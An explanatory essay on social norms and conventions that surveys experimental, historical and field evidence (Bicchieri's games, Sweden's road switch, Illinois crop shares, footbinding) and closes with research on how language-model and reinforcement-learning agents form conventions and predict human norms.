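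The rules may have given people another reason to refuse. As Skyrms describes them, a person who refused while the other committed saw the device's recommendation before choosing. The row player could then follow a recommendation of X or Z, play X when the recommendation was Y, and average 4. If that is how the experiment worked, refusing was better whatever the other player did, and the result reveals little about coarse correlated equilibria. Skyrms calls the evidence thin and notes that the game's Nash equilibrium may have been too easy to find. The experiment doesn't support the idea that people readily adopt coarse correlated equilibria, but it is only weak evidence that they can't.

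### When what people do conflicts with what they approve of

Recommendation experiments keep the payoffs fixed and try to change what players expect of each other. Testing Bicchieri's theory also requires evidence that expectations change what people want, which a dictator game is well suited to provide. One person, the dictator, decides how to divide money with a stranger who has no say. A dictator who cares only about her own money should keep all of it whatever anybody else does, so a signal of Aumann's kind could never make her give any away. If she gives more after learning about other dictators, the information must have affected her motives. The game can't show how people coordinate, because the dictator has nobody to coordinate with.

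Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the Right Thing*, told some dictators what most people in an earlier session had done, and told others what most earlier subjects thought one ought to do. Each message had a generous and a selfish version, and further groups received both kinds of information. Bicchieri and Sontuoso report that both kinds influenced the dictators' expectations and choices as long as they didn't conflict. When one pointed to generosity and the other to selfishness, only the information about behaviour affected what dictators did. Bicchieri and Xiao also measured the dictators' expectations and found that, once they accounted for what a dictator expected others to do, her beliefs about what others approved of had no significant effect on her choice.

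Bicchieri's definition predicts this result for a dictator who hears that people approve of generosity but don't practise it. Following a social norm requires both expectations, and she lacks the empirical one. A police officer who discovers that her colleagues take bribes is in the same position, even if they all still say that bribery is wrong. The definition fits the reverse case less well. If dictators follow others' generous behaviour while believing that others approve of selfishness, they are responding only to an empirical expectation, which Bicchieri would call following a descriptive norm.

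Approval also matters. Arthur Schram and Gary Charness found in 2015 that dictators' choices changed when they learned what a group of uninvolved people thought they ought to do. Bicchieri and Dimant (2019), in *Nudging with Care*, point out that people who are told a behaviour is common tend to infer that others approve of it. People who are told that others approve of a behaviour don't necessarily infer that it is common, because people can say they approve of something without doing it. Information about behaviour can therefore change both expectations, while information about approval may change only one. Information about behaviour may have more influence partly because of what it suggests about approval.

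Bicchieri and Dimant write that what others do frequently influences people more than what others approve of when the two conflict, as with a sign against littering in a place full of rubbish. Seeing many people break a rule also suggests that nobody will punish the next person who does. They add that telling people only what most others approve of is not enough to produce prosocial behaviour, citing an experiment they ran with Silvia Sonderegger. By the same reasoning, a campaign against corruption can backfire if it stresses how common corruption is.

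### Choosing the convenient norm

Expectations about approval matter most clearly when other people can judge someone's actions. Bicchieri and Sontuoso describe an experiment by Bicchieri and Alex Chavez (2010) that used the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes a division of money and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. The proposer could offer an equal split of $5 each, keep $8 and offer $2, or let a coin decide between these two divisions. Most subjects believed that most others considered both the equal split and the coin fair.

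When responders knew about the coin and could see whether the proposer had used it, proposers chose it more often than under any other condition. When responders didn't know that the coin existed, proposers chose the equal split much more often than the coin. In a third version, responders knew about the coin but couldn't tell whether an $8 division came from the coin or from the proposer, and the proposers' most common choice was to take the $8. The versions differed in whether responders expected the coin and whether they could detect a proposer who had ignored it, but proposers had no reason to change their idea of fairness from one version to the next.

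People also favour themselves when two norms apply. In 2010, Xiao and Bicchieri reported a trust game in which an investor could transfer a fixed sum to another player, the trustee, who could return some of it. When both started with the same amount, returning money satisfied both a norm of reciprocity and a norm of equality, and most trustees returned some. When the investor started with twice as much, returning money would have made the two less equal, and most trustees kept everything. Bicchieri and Hugo Mercier later asked uninvolved people, who agreed that equality was the more appropriate rule in that case, so the trustees weren't simply making excuses. Investors who started with more had also correctly expected to get less back.

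Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber used a coordination game to measure such shared judgements. In their 2013 study, subjects rated how socially appropriate various choices in a dictator game were, and earned money if their rating matched the most common one. They were therefore paid to report what they thought others would say, whatever their own opinion. The ratings helped to predict how other people behaved in several versions of the dictator game. In this respect, the subjects came to the laboratory already sharing a correlating device, as Gintis's theory assumes but doesn't explain.

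Ernesto Reuben and Arno Riedl came closer to observing how groups acquire a norm. In their 2013 experiment, people contributed to a shared project that benefited everyone, and the members of some groups differed in how much they had, could give or stood to gain. When members could not punish one another, every group drifted towards contributing nothing. When they could, some groups came to contribute as much as possible, and others settled on contributions that were fair relative to what the rest gave. Outsiders saw merit in both rules. The opportunity to punish made a norm of contributing possible, but groups with that opportunity did not all adopt the same norm.

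## Historical and field evidence: similar problems, different norms

In the laboratory, groups playing the same game for the same payoffs developed different codes and different rules about contributing. Outside the laboratory, nobody controls the payoffs, so it is harder to tell whether two societies face the same problem. Theories of norms as correlating devices hold that the actions, payoffs and information in a situation determine which patterns of behaviour are stable, and that history determines which of those patterns a society settles on. Skyrms, in *Evolution, Norms, and the Social Contract*, applies this to whole societies. An evolutionary theory predicts several equilibria, and accidents of history can lead societies to different ones, whereas traditional theories of the social contract try to identify the one agreement that all rational people would accept.

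This claim is hard to test because, when two groups have different norms, a defender can credit history and a critic can reply that the payoffs differed in some way nobody noticed. Testing it requires measuring payoffs separately from behaviour. If the claim is right, norms should sometimes change while payoffs stay the same, groups with similar payoffs should sometimes have different norms, and some norms should outlast their original reason. Evidence that norms nearly always change with payoffs, or that properly measured circumstances explain the differences between groups, would count against history's role. If people kept for generations to a pattern that each of them had good reason to abandon, that would count against the role of structure.

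### Which side of the road

Two drivers who meet head-on pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. The game has two equally good equilibria, and drivers know which to expect today from what others did yesterday. Until 1967 Swedes drove on the left, while the rest of continental Europe drove on the right. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, describes how the whole country changed sides at five o'clock one Sunday morning that September.

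Drivers could not have made this change one at a time. Suppose a safe meeting is worth 1 and a collision 0. If 1% of drivers have moved to the right, a driver averages 0.99 by keeping left and 0.01 by keeping right. Moving to the right is better only once more than half of the others have done so, and reaching that point means passing through a stage at which half of all meetings end in a collision. Mackie gives an example from Pakistan, where people drive on the left. A local religious party decreed that the pious must drive on the right, then withdrew the decree within two weeks, after several serious accidents. The party could at best make people expect its followers to change, whereas the Swedish government could make everyone expect everyone else to change at the same moment.

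However, payoffs in Sweden had also changed before the switch, so it is not a clean case of a change in norms alone. Traffic across the border had increased, and foreign visitors and Swedes abroad were causing accidents by driving on the wrong side. Driving on the left had become the worse of the two equilibria, but it was still an equilibrium, since a Swede who kept right on the Saturday before the switch would have crashed. The change in payoffs explains why the authorities wanted to switch, but switching required an event that changed everybody's expectations at once.

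### Crop shares in Illinois

Many American farmers pay for rented land with a share of the crop. In theory the share should vary with the quality of the soil, the skill of the farmer and other factors. In *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, Young and Burke (2000) examined 935 such contracts from a 1995 survey in Illinois and found that nearly all of them gave the tenant a half, three fifths or two thirds. In the north of the state, 95% of contracts divided the crop equally. In the south only 14% did, while 31% gave the tenant three fifths and 54% gave two thirds.

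A landlord and a tenant are bargaining over how to share the crop. Both gain if they agree, and any share that leaves each better off than walking away can be an equilibrium. Each knows from local custom what the other will expect. Farmers at the other end of the state use a different share, which is another possible equilibrium.

Soil varies a great deal within each region. In a single county, the best farms are often nearly twice as productive as the worst, as measured by yields from test plots with the same types of soil. Yet farms with very different soil use the same share. Young and Burke doubt that landlords and tenants are just rounding the economically correct share to the nearest simple fraction. If they were, an equal split would have to be about right for most farms both in Illinois and in West Bengal, where two thirds of the contracts in a 1970s survey also divided the rice crop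 in half.

In their model, a landlord cares about his rent and also about using the same contract as his neighbours. They illustrate it with an invented state where the soil is of high or medium quality in the north and medium or low quality in the south. A farm yields 85 on high-quality soil, 70 on medium and 60 on low. Shares come in steps of 10%, and tenants can earn 32 elsewhere. The table shows what a tenant earns if each landlord simply maximises his rent and if each region has its own custom.

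| Soil | No custom | Northern custom: 50% | Southern custom: 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (85) | 34 (40% share) | 42.5 | – |
| Medium (70) | 35 (50% share) | 35 | 42 |
| Low (60) | 36 (60% share) | – | 36 |

Two regional customs can persist within a state even when people wish to conform. A single custom would have to give tenants at least 60% of the crop, because those on low-quality soil would leave if they received half, which is worth only 30 there. Each northern landlord would then lose 7 or 8.5 compared with an equal split. If the north keeps its own custom, only the farms along the boundary differ from their neighbours. In a large state, the extra rent outweighs this lack of conformity, so two regional customs have the higher potential, the quantity that determines which pattern of customs is most likely in the long run. When Young and Burke simulated 200 farms, a stronger wish to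 conform made each region more uniform but did not merge the two customs.

History matters less to this result than the phrase "local custom" suggests. The boundary between the real customs roughly follows the southern limit of the last major glaciation, which left better soil to the north. Given the soils, the model predicts which region will be more generous to tenants, wherever the process starts. But a farm's own circumstances can't explain why a tenant on medium soil should earn 35 on one side of the boundary and 42 on the other. Young and Burke found this pattern in Illinois too, where most southern contracts give the tenant substantially more than northern contracts do on equally good soil. Better-paid work elsewhere can't explain the difference, since average wages are lower in the south.

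### Custom or incentives

Allen and Lueck (2007), in *Customs and Incentives in Contracts*, explain the same fractions without any wish to conform. A tenant who gets only part of the crop works less than he would for the whole of it. He also overworks the soil, because he doesn't bear the full cost of exhausting it. A larger share makes him work harder but treat the soil worse. The share that best balances the two is

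$$s^* = \frac{w\delta + r/m}{w\delta + r}.$$

Here $w$ is the cost of a unit of effort, and $r$ is the cost of using up a unit of soil fertility, of which the tenant bears only $r/m$. $\delta$ measures how strongly his effort responds to a larger share, relative to how strongly his soil use responds. If $w\delta$ equals $r$, the formula becomes $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{2m}$, which approaches one half when the tenant bears almost none of the cost of lost fertility. With one more input that the tenant pays for alone, such as seed, the limit rises to two thirds, and with another to three quarters. If the landlord pays the same fraction of an input's cost as he receives of the crop, that input no longer distorts the tenant's choices and drops out of the calculation.

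This fits a difference within Illinois, where landlords shared input costs in 96% of northern contracts but only 33% of southern ones. In Nebraska and South Dakota, Allen and Lueck found that equal division of corn and soybeans was the dominant contract when the parties shared input costs, but made up barely a fifth of contracts when they didn't. Farmers in those states who paid cash rent agreed on 140 different amounts per acre, so they could evidently bargain over small differences.

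The simple fractions depend on the assumption that $w\delta$ equals $r$. Allen and Lueck defend this as a choice of units, but both quantities are costs per unit of soil use, so changing the units scales both equally and cannot make them equal. If $w\delta$ were one and a half times $r$, the limit with two inputs would be three fifths instead of a half. The link between input costs and crop shares doesn't depend on this assumption. But it doesn't explain why landlords in one region share input costs and those in another mostly do not, a difference that may be part of the custom.

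A better test is who benefits from good soil. If contracts are fitted to each farm, a tenant on better land should earn no more than an equally skilled tenant who does the same work on poorer land. Burke (2015), in *The Distributional Effects of Contractual Norms*, studied the accounts of more than 6,000 Illinois farms from 1980 to 1994. She found that tenants on better land kept a sizable part of its extra value, even after she allowed for other inputs, the quality of their labour and risk. She also did not find that the best tenants ended up on the best land, which Allen and Lueck's explanation requires. She does not conclude that the custom is wasteful, since a landlord may prefer giving up some rent to haggling with someone he has to work with afterwards.

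The evidence is mixed. Allen and Lueck cite another study of Illinois in which shares did depend on soil quality. Most plausibly, incentives and average soil quality narrow the range of workable customs, and individual farms then follow the local custom even though its share doesn't quite suit them. None of these surveys covers a region while it was switching customs, so they can't show whether a custom can change while payoffs stay the same.

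### The end of footbinding

For about a thousand years, Chinese families bound their daughters' feet. They bent a girl's smaller toes under the sole and wrapped the foot tightly, day and night, so that it grew to only about four inches. Binding was agonising, left women barely able to walk and may have killed one girl in ten. By 1835 the practice affected between 50% and 80% of women, depending on the place.

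According to Mackie, families continued footbinding because of the marriage market. Parents believed that respectable families would not accept a bride with natural feet, and men took bound feet as a sign that a wife would be faithful. Everyone would have been better off in the alternative equilibrium, where people married without footbinding, but a family that gave it up alone risked leaving its daughter unmarried. The Manchu rulers banned footbinding in 1665 and condemned it again in 1847, but failed to end it.

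In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. A Chinese society founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. Mackie cites figures for Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, where the proportion of girls with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and to zero in 1919.

A simple calculation shows why both halves of the pledge mattered. Suppose a family values a good marriage at 10 and the harm from binding at 4. A daughter with bound feet is sure to marry, for a net gain of 6. A daughter with natural feet marries only if she meets a family that accepts her. If a share $x$ of families do, her expected gain is $10x$, so parents will stop binding only if $x$ is above 60%. Now suppose the accepting families also refuse brides with bound feet. The expected net gain from binding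 falls to $10(1-x) - 4$, and the threshold falls to 30%. If the members of a society marry mainly among themselves, they can pass the threshold at once, even if they are a small share of the country. A ban does not change expectations in this way if parents doubt that other families will obey it.

Mackie also argues that footbinding outlasted its original purpose. On his account, it began among emperors and rich men who kept many women and wanted to be sure that the children were their own. Families of lower status copied it as they competed to marry their daughters upwards. An ordinary man with one wife had little need for it, but by then his parents expected it of any suitable bride. There is little evidence for this origin, and other scholars have proposed that footbinding started as a display of wealth or as a way to distinguish the Chinese from northern invaders.

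Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips (2018), in *Economic correlates of footbinding*, dispute that marriage explains footbinding. They analysed interviews with more than 7,000 elderly women from inland, mostly rural China, 57% of whom had had their feet bound. Girls who spun, wove or did other handicrafts, especially for sale, were more likely to have been bound. Knowing of a ban as a girl made no difference to whether a woman had been bound. Earlier research on these women had found that, for most of them, bound feet did not improve their chances of marrying or of marrying into a richer family. The practice ended even though women still believed that it improved those chances.

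If footbinding served to keep girls at their handwork, it could have ended simply because that work lost its value. Payoffs would then explain the change, and no campaign to shift expectations would have been needed. But the interviews cannot establish that footbinding served this purpose. The girls' feet were bound at about age 5 on average, and those who learned to spin did so at about 11. Their parents may have planned years ahead, or they may have given sedentary work to girls who already found it hard to walk. The women were also among the last generations to have their feet bound, when the marriage market may already have changed. Knowing about a ban is also different from belonging to a pledge society, and Mackie himself thinks the early bans failed.

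The persistence of women's beliefs is a more serious problem for Mackie. In his account, parents stop binding when they come to expect that a daughter with natural feet will marry just as well, but many women evidently never came to expect this. Footbinding remains the best historical candidate for a norm that collapsed while payoffs stayed much the same, though whether it did so is unsettled. The question matters in practice because Mackie recommended pledge societies as a way to end female genital cutting in Africa, while Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips want researchers to look for economic causes there too.

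Researchers also disagree about how quickly such change happens. Young expects norms to stay stable for long periods and then shift suddenly, as in Tinghsien. Gelfand, Gavrilets and Nunn (2023), in *Norm Dynamics*, hold that norms typically change gradually. Among the women in the inland interviews, footbinding declined over roughly half a century, at different times in different counties. That could be gradual change, but villages that changed suddenly in different decades would produce the same average.

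### Why owners usually keep what they have

In a Hawk-Dove contest over territory, prior possession can signal who fights and who retreats. The contestants can respect possession or follow the opposite rule, under which the owner gives way. Hume, in a passage Young quotes, argued that the rule of stable possession arose gradually as people repeatedly experienced the inconvenience of breaking it.

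Hume's explanation would work equally well for the opposite rule, under which the owner yields to the newcomer, since people who kept breaking that rule would also get into fights. If historical accident made either rule equally likely, both should be common, and the chance that twenty independent populations would all favour the owner would be about one in a million. Real populations are not independent, because neighbours copy one another and related species inherit similar behaviour. Still, respect for possession is so widespread among people, and the defence of territory so common among animals, that chance alone is a poor explanation.

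This is probably because holding a territory has value in itself, as Foley and colleagues inferred from their simulations. A farmer who loses a sown field also loses the crop, and an animal that loses its territory has to learn where to find food somewhere else.

Structure may thus determine that possession matters without determining what qualifies as possession. One person may have seen the land first, another camped on it first and a third fenced it first. Any of these signs can prevent a fight if everybody uses the same one. Unlike Hindriks and Guala's butterflies, people can choose among such signs and argue about them, so past decisions can have the most influence here.

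### Causes that the observer missed

A critic could object that the observer in each of these cases overlooked some difference in ecology, technology or power. Gelfand and colleagues compare the spread of norms to biological evolution, saying that norms with a greater net benefit become more common. On this view, neighbouring societies have different norms mainly because their environments differ or once did, and a harmful norm may have suited an earlier environment. As for power, Mackie thinks mutilation was the better equilibrium for an emperor and the worse one for the women he controlled. If he could impose it on them, the outcome reflected unequal power rather than a historical accident among equals.

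Studies that trace present behaviour to events centuries ago also face a statistical problem, which the economist Morgan Kelly has pressed. Places near each other tend to be alike in many ways, so they do not provide independent evidence. Suppose a researcher compares 100 counties and finds a link between their medieval past and their present norms, with an estimated effect four times its standard error (a measure of how much the estimate might vary by chance). If the counties were independent, chance would almost never produce such a result. But suppose the counties form ten regions, and all the counties in a region have the same past and the same norms today. The researcher then has only ten independent observations, and the estimate is little more than one standard error from zero, which often happens by chance.

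This criticism concerns how much confidence such a study deserves. History may still have had a real effect even if the study's result is weak. Researchers can allow for the resemblance between neighbours when they calculate their margins of error. They can also compare places just across an old border from each other, if the land and climate are the same on both sides. This method suits Illinois poorly because customs there change roughly where the soils do.

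Researchers can also compare groups that live in the same place. Young describes a study by Kaivan Munshi and Jacques Myaux (2006) of 70 villages in Bangladesh with both Muslim and Hindu inhabitants. Over eleven years, a woman was more likely to use contraception if it was common among women of her own religion in the village. Its use among women of the other religion had no significant effect. The two groups had the same clinics, markets and weather, so a cause that affected the whole village cannot easily explain the result. But women may have learned about contraception mainly from friends of their own religion, in which case they were sharing information rather than following a norm.

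Experimenters can remove hidden differences altogether. In a study by Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli (2015), which Young also describes, between 24 and 96 people met in pairs for 25 rounds and tried to suggest the same name for a pictured face. In one typical run, each person could meet only four neighbours on a ring, and by the tenth round five local names had formed, with contested borders between them. In another, anyone could meet anyone, and a single name displaced all the rest. The structure, through its pattern of contacts, determined whether one norm or several emerged, but nothing in the set-up determined which names won. Patches like those in Illinois can therefore arise without any difference in soil, though this does not prove that the Illinois patches did.

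The American social security system originally encouraged people to retire at 65. In the early 1960s the government changed the rules so that people could expect about the same total benefits if they retired at any age from 62 to 65. According to Young, retirements still peaked at 65 until well into the 1990s. Because we know when the payoffs changed, this case is better documented than footbinding as an example of a norm that outlasted its original reason. It is less clear that the norm was coordinating anyone. Some people may have wanted to retire with their friends, but others may have treated 65 as the normal age to avoid a difficult calculation.

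### Degrees of arbitrariness

Structure and history can both help explain the same norm. In *Measuring Conventionality*, O'Connor (2020) argues that arbitrariness comes in degrees and proposes measuring it by how different the solution to a social problem could have been. In her view, most useful social traits are conventional to some extent, and most conventions are useful.

Her measure comes from information theory, whose standard measure of uncertainty is entropy. If history could be run again many times, and norm $i$ emerged in a proportion $p_i$ of the runs, the entropy would be

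$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

The entropy is 0 if the same norm always emerges, 1 bit if two norms are equally likely, and 0.47 bits if one of two norms emerges nine times in ten. For the side of the road, it must have been close to 1 bit in an isolated country with no traffic. It would be much lower in a small country whose neighbours all drive on the right, even with the same cars and roads. For Young's pairs of hunters, who in the long run hunt hares 99% of the time, it is 0.08 bits, so an observer who knew the payoffs could usually predict what they would hunt.

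Entropy also depends on how finely one describes the norm. "The possessor keeps the land" may have an entropy close to 0, because owners usually have more at stake. But if eight signs of possession would all work equally well, the choice among them adds 3 bits. Structure can therefore explain a society's broad norm even when only history can explain many of its details.

Nobody can rerun history, so the proportions have to come from a model, which may leave out something important, or from many societies that developed independently, which are hard to find. If a norm arose independently several times, as ownership probably did, comparing the cases can give at least a rough idea of the proportions. A practice that began once and spread by imitation, as footbinding seems to have done, provides only one observation.

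A norm that could easily have been different may still be very hard to change. O'Connor's later paper *Convention for One* treats stability as a matter of degree too. Fashions change constantly, while a rule as widespread and institutionalised as driving on the right hardly changes. Before anyone drove, a small chance event might have been enough to put Sweden on either side of the road. By 1967, the government had to set a date for everyone to switch sides.

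## AI systems that form norms and learn human ones

A foreigner who drove into Sweden a week after it switched to driving on the right only had to learn which side to use, and she could see that from the traffic. Most customs are harder to learn because what people do depends on a signal that a newcomer may not notice. AI systems that deal with people, or with one another, often face the same problem.

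### The newcomer's problem

Suppose the people of a town repeatedly play Aumann's version of Chicken in pairs. Each person gets 7 for being aggressive towards someone who yields, 2 for yielding to an aggressor, 6 if both yield, and nothing if neither does. By custom, the person going uphill yields when the town clock shows an even minute, and the person going downhill yields when it shows an odd one. The clock works like a coin flip that both people can see, so the locals never clash and average 4.5 each.

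A newcomer who hasn't noticed the clock sees only that everyone yields half the time. The table shows how she would do against a local who follows the custom.

| What the newcomer does | Her average | The local's average | Share of clashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the clock | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Always yields | 4 | 6.5 | 0 |
| Yields half the time, at random | 3.75 | 3.75 | 1/4 |
| Is always aggressive | 3.5 | 1 | 1/2 |
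| Reads the clock backwards | 3 | 3 | 1/2 |

If she copies only how often the locals yield, a quarter of her encounters end in a clash. She can do better if she also knows the payoffs. Aggression is worthwhile only if the other person yields more than two thirds of the time, and the locals yield half the time, so without the clock's signal her best plan is always to yield. Her average payoff is then 4, and the local's is 6.5. But once the locals learn that she always yields, they can ignore the clock and be aggressive every time, which gives them 7 and leaves her with 2.

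To earn 4.5, she has to find the clock. Suppose she can think of 1,000 two-valued features of an encounter that might be the signal, and each could be read in either direction, which makes 2,000 possible rules. If the features vary independently, a wrong rule has an even chance of fitting any one encounter. After ten encounters, about two wrong rules will still fit everything she has seen, and after twenty, almost certainly none will. So the search is easy if the true signal is on her list and doesn't always coincide with another feature. Models of norms usually start after this step. Puelma Touzel, for instance, assumes that an agent has already picked out the relevant signal from everything it observes.

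She also needs to know why the locals comply. They may follow the clock only because others do, or also because they think people ought to. The two cases look the same as long as everyone complies, but if she makes a mistake in the second case, the locals may blame her or refuse to deal with her. In Bicchieri's terms, she can learn the empirical expectation from a record of smooth encounters, but not the normative one.

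### Language models that agree on a name

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text to predict how a text continues. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether groups of them can form a convention. Each group had 24 agents, all running the same model. Two agents at a time each chose a letter from the same list of ten, and both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see the results of its last five encounters, but its instructions didn't mention that it belonged to a group.

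With each of the four language models tested, the groups came to agree on a single letter. Groups of up to 200 agents did so at a similar speed. The points explain why the agents agreed but not which letter they chose, since every letter was worth the same. In the standard mathematical model of this game, every letter is equally likely to win, but with the language models some letters won much more often than others, and the most frequent winners differed from model to model.

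One cause was that some models preferred certain letters from the start. When the list contained the whole alphabet, agents overwhelmingly picked A. But groups also favoured one letter when individual agents had no measurable preference. Ashery and colleagues traced this in a game where agents running Llama 3.1 chose between two letters, Q and M. Agents chose M 51% of the time in their first encounter and 49% in their second, but 56% in their third. The model reacted differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M against a partner's Q, and then Q against a partner's M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Such differences made M more common, so agents met it more often, and the group settled on it.

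M wins because of the way these players learn, which complicates the contrast between structure and history. The payoffs don't favour M, but it would probably win again if the experiment were repeated, so its success isn't just an accident of the early rounds. An observer who knew only the payoffs would miss this cause, just as they would miss the role of partner choice in Foley and colleagues' simulations.

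Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a group holds to its letter by adding agents that always chose the other one. In comparable experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to change a convention. Among the language models, the share needed ranged from 2% (about one agent in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter the group had started with. Groups running Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter even when no such agents were added.

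Researchers have since tested newer models. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, a study from May 2026, measured how the opinion an agent adopts depends on the opinions around it, in groups of 20 to 500 agents running GPT-5 mini, Gemma 3 or Qwen3. It describes the results with a model that physicists developed for magnets. In its usual form, an agent chooses opinion A over opinion B with probability

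$$P(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[1 + \tanh(\beta m + h)\bigr].$$

Here $m$ is the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 if everyone holds B to 1 if everyone holds A. $\beta$ measures how strongly the majority influences an agent, and $h$ measures the agent's own bias towards A. If $\beta$ is 2 and $h$ is −0.2, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses A only 40% of the time. But if most of the group already holds A, the group can settle with more than 96% of its members holding A, even though each of them leans slightly towards B.

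In the experiments, the majority's influence stayed the same or grew slightly in larger groups, while the bias tended to shrink. Larger groups are therefore at least as likely to get stuck on an opinion that their members would not have chosen alone, which testing one agent at a time would not reveal. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) likewise found that interaction can amplify an individual bias, override it or create a new one. Above a certain size, the convention that won in its simulated groups could be predicted deterministically from the starting point. Chance in particular encounters therefore matters mainly in small groups, while the outcome in large ones depends on the initial split of opinion.

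*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), a review of this research, objects that experimenters decide what is at stake, so the outcomes follow largely from the payoffs, as the older formal models predict. That is a fair account of why agents agree on some letter, but not of which letter they agree on. Payoffs alone also can't explain why different models did so differently in the same game in an experiment that the review itself describes. Vallinder and Hughes (2025) had groups of twelve agents decide how much to give one another over twelve rounds, and repeated this for ten generations. Cooperation rose among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those running GPT-4o, while groups running Gemini 1.5 Flash often collapsed.

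The review's objection matters more outside the laboratory. A firm might tell an AI agent to get a good deal from a supplier, and the agent may also be trying to help the supplier's own agent. Neither aim has a score attached, so the agent has to work out the payoffs as well as the signal, which no agent in the naming game had to do.

### Learning from punishment

No answer in the naming game is wrong in a way that anyone would resent. Other researchers have built agents that punish one another and watched which rules emerge. Most of these agents use reinforcement learning, meaning they learn by trial and error to increase a numerical reward.

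In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), every agent can see every punishment. Each agent trains a classifier to predict whether the group would punish a given behaviour. It gets a small extra reward for punishing behaviour that its classifier predicts the group would punish, and loses some reward for punishing anything else.

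The agents live in a simulated field with red, green and blue berries. A colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so everyone gains if they all plant the same one. Half of the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from other colours, and the other half get twice as much from green. Planting takes time that an agent could spend eating, so each agent would also rather leave the planting to others. Agents with the classifier planted more of a single colour than agents without it, and earned more even after subtracting the reward they lost by being punished. They didn't punish less often overall, so the gain must have come from a change in what they punished.

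Some groups settled on blue, which none of the agents preferred. If agents happened to plant blue early on and punish those who didn't work, the classifiers learned to label planting blue as approved, and the agents then enforced it. Unlike Duffy and Feltovich's subjects, the agents had no bad recommendation to reject. By the time blue had spread, an agent that planted another colour risked punishment.

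The classifier's forecast only partly resembles a normative expectation, because it predicts disapproval but does not represent what is right. The experiment shows one way such expectations can fulfil themselves, a step missing from Bicchieri's account according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But the designers built in the motivation to punish as the group does, so the experiment doesn't explain where it comes from.

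Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop the classifiers from learning after an early phase of training. In a second game, about cleaning up pollution, agents whose classifiers kept learning did well at first and then got worse. One possible reason is that once a norm succeeds and nobody misbehaves, nobody gets punished, and the classifier may forget that the behaviour was forbidden. A newcomer who learns only from punishments would have the same difficulty, because she would least often see anyone enforce the rules that people keep best. Agents in the pollution game also learned less well if they saw only nearby punishments.

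Raphael Köster and colleagues found in 2022 that even a pointless rule can help simulated agents learn. The agents had to avoid a poisonous berry, but its effects were delayed, which made it hard to connect them to the berry. They learned to avoid it faster when eating it was taboo and other agents punished those who ate it. Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, improved their results further by giving them more practice at recognising and punishing violations. The second taboo helped only because there was also an important rule to learn, but the result still gives a newcomer a reason not to dismiss a custom just because it seems to serve no purpose.

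Norms can also get people to do necessary jobs that pay badly. Suppose four hunters earn 5 each as long as a fifth person guards the camp, and the guard earns 1. Everyone would rather hunt, but if nobody guards, they may lose everything. If each hunter gives the guard 0.8, all five end up with 4.2. In *The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2023), a norm is a table that sets how much a person in one role rewards or punishes a person in another. The simulation makes small random changes to the table and keeps those that raise the group's average payoff, after subtracting a penalty for each rule. The norms that emerged worked like the hunters' payments, and groups with these norms earned more than groups of purely selfish or purely altruistic individuals.

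When extra rules were penalized, independent runs tended to reach similar, simpler norms, so the outcome depended less on history. But every member of these groups applies the table automatically, and the simulation keeps a change only if it benefits the group. Neither is true of the berry planters, so they could end up enforcing the planting of blue berries.

### Predicting what people find appropriate

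Language models are trained on a large amount of writing about human customs. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested how much they had learned, using 555 everyday scenarios such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. A group of 555 Americans rated how appropriate each scenario was from 0 to 9, and the models had to predict the average rating.

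GPT-4.5's ratings differed from the average human rating by a mean of 0.68 points, less than those of any of the 555 participants. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each came closer than at least 98% of participants. The models tended to make the same mistakes. Three of the four badly underrated reading in church, perhaps because they took it to mean reading a private book rather than a hymnal.

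The comparison favours the models, because they predicted the average while the people only gave their own opinions. Someone who rates a scenario 9, knowing that most others would say 6, is counted as wrong by 3. A follow-up by the same group, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, removes this problem by asking 320 people to estimate the norm as well. The six models it tested still clearly outperformed the average person.

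These studies measure what people approve of, which is closer to the normative expectation than to the empirical one. A model could predict every rating without any information about how often people read in church. The match is still imperfect, because a normative expectation is a belief about other people's opinions, and such beliefs can be wrong. A private survey of Bicchieri's reluctant veil wearers might find that going without a veil is acceptable, but a newcomer who acted on that could meet unexpected disapproval. Strimling and colleagues argue that people who rate a behaviour are reporting what they take the shared standard to be, in which case the ratings would reflect beliefs about others' opinions. The questionnaire can't show whether people reported the shared standard or their own opinion.

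The United States is also an easy case. A model can score well by knowing norms that most societies share, such as that laughing is more appropriate at a party than at a funeral. Knowing a local norm means knowing where a society differs from others. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested models' knowledge of these differences against a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have successors.

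All four models underestimated how much societies differ, predicting differences less than half the size of the real ones. For a typical scenario, the correlation across societies between a model's estimates and the survey results was only 0.23 to 0.33. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a model with a correlation of 0.3 would correctly pick the more permissive of two random societies about six times in ten, compared with five for guessing. The models did much better on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences in matters they consider vulgar. They did worst on ordinary behaviour such as talking.

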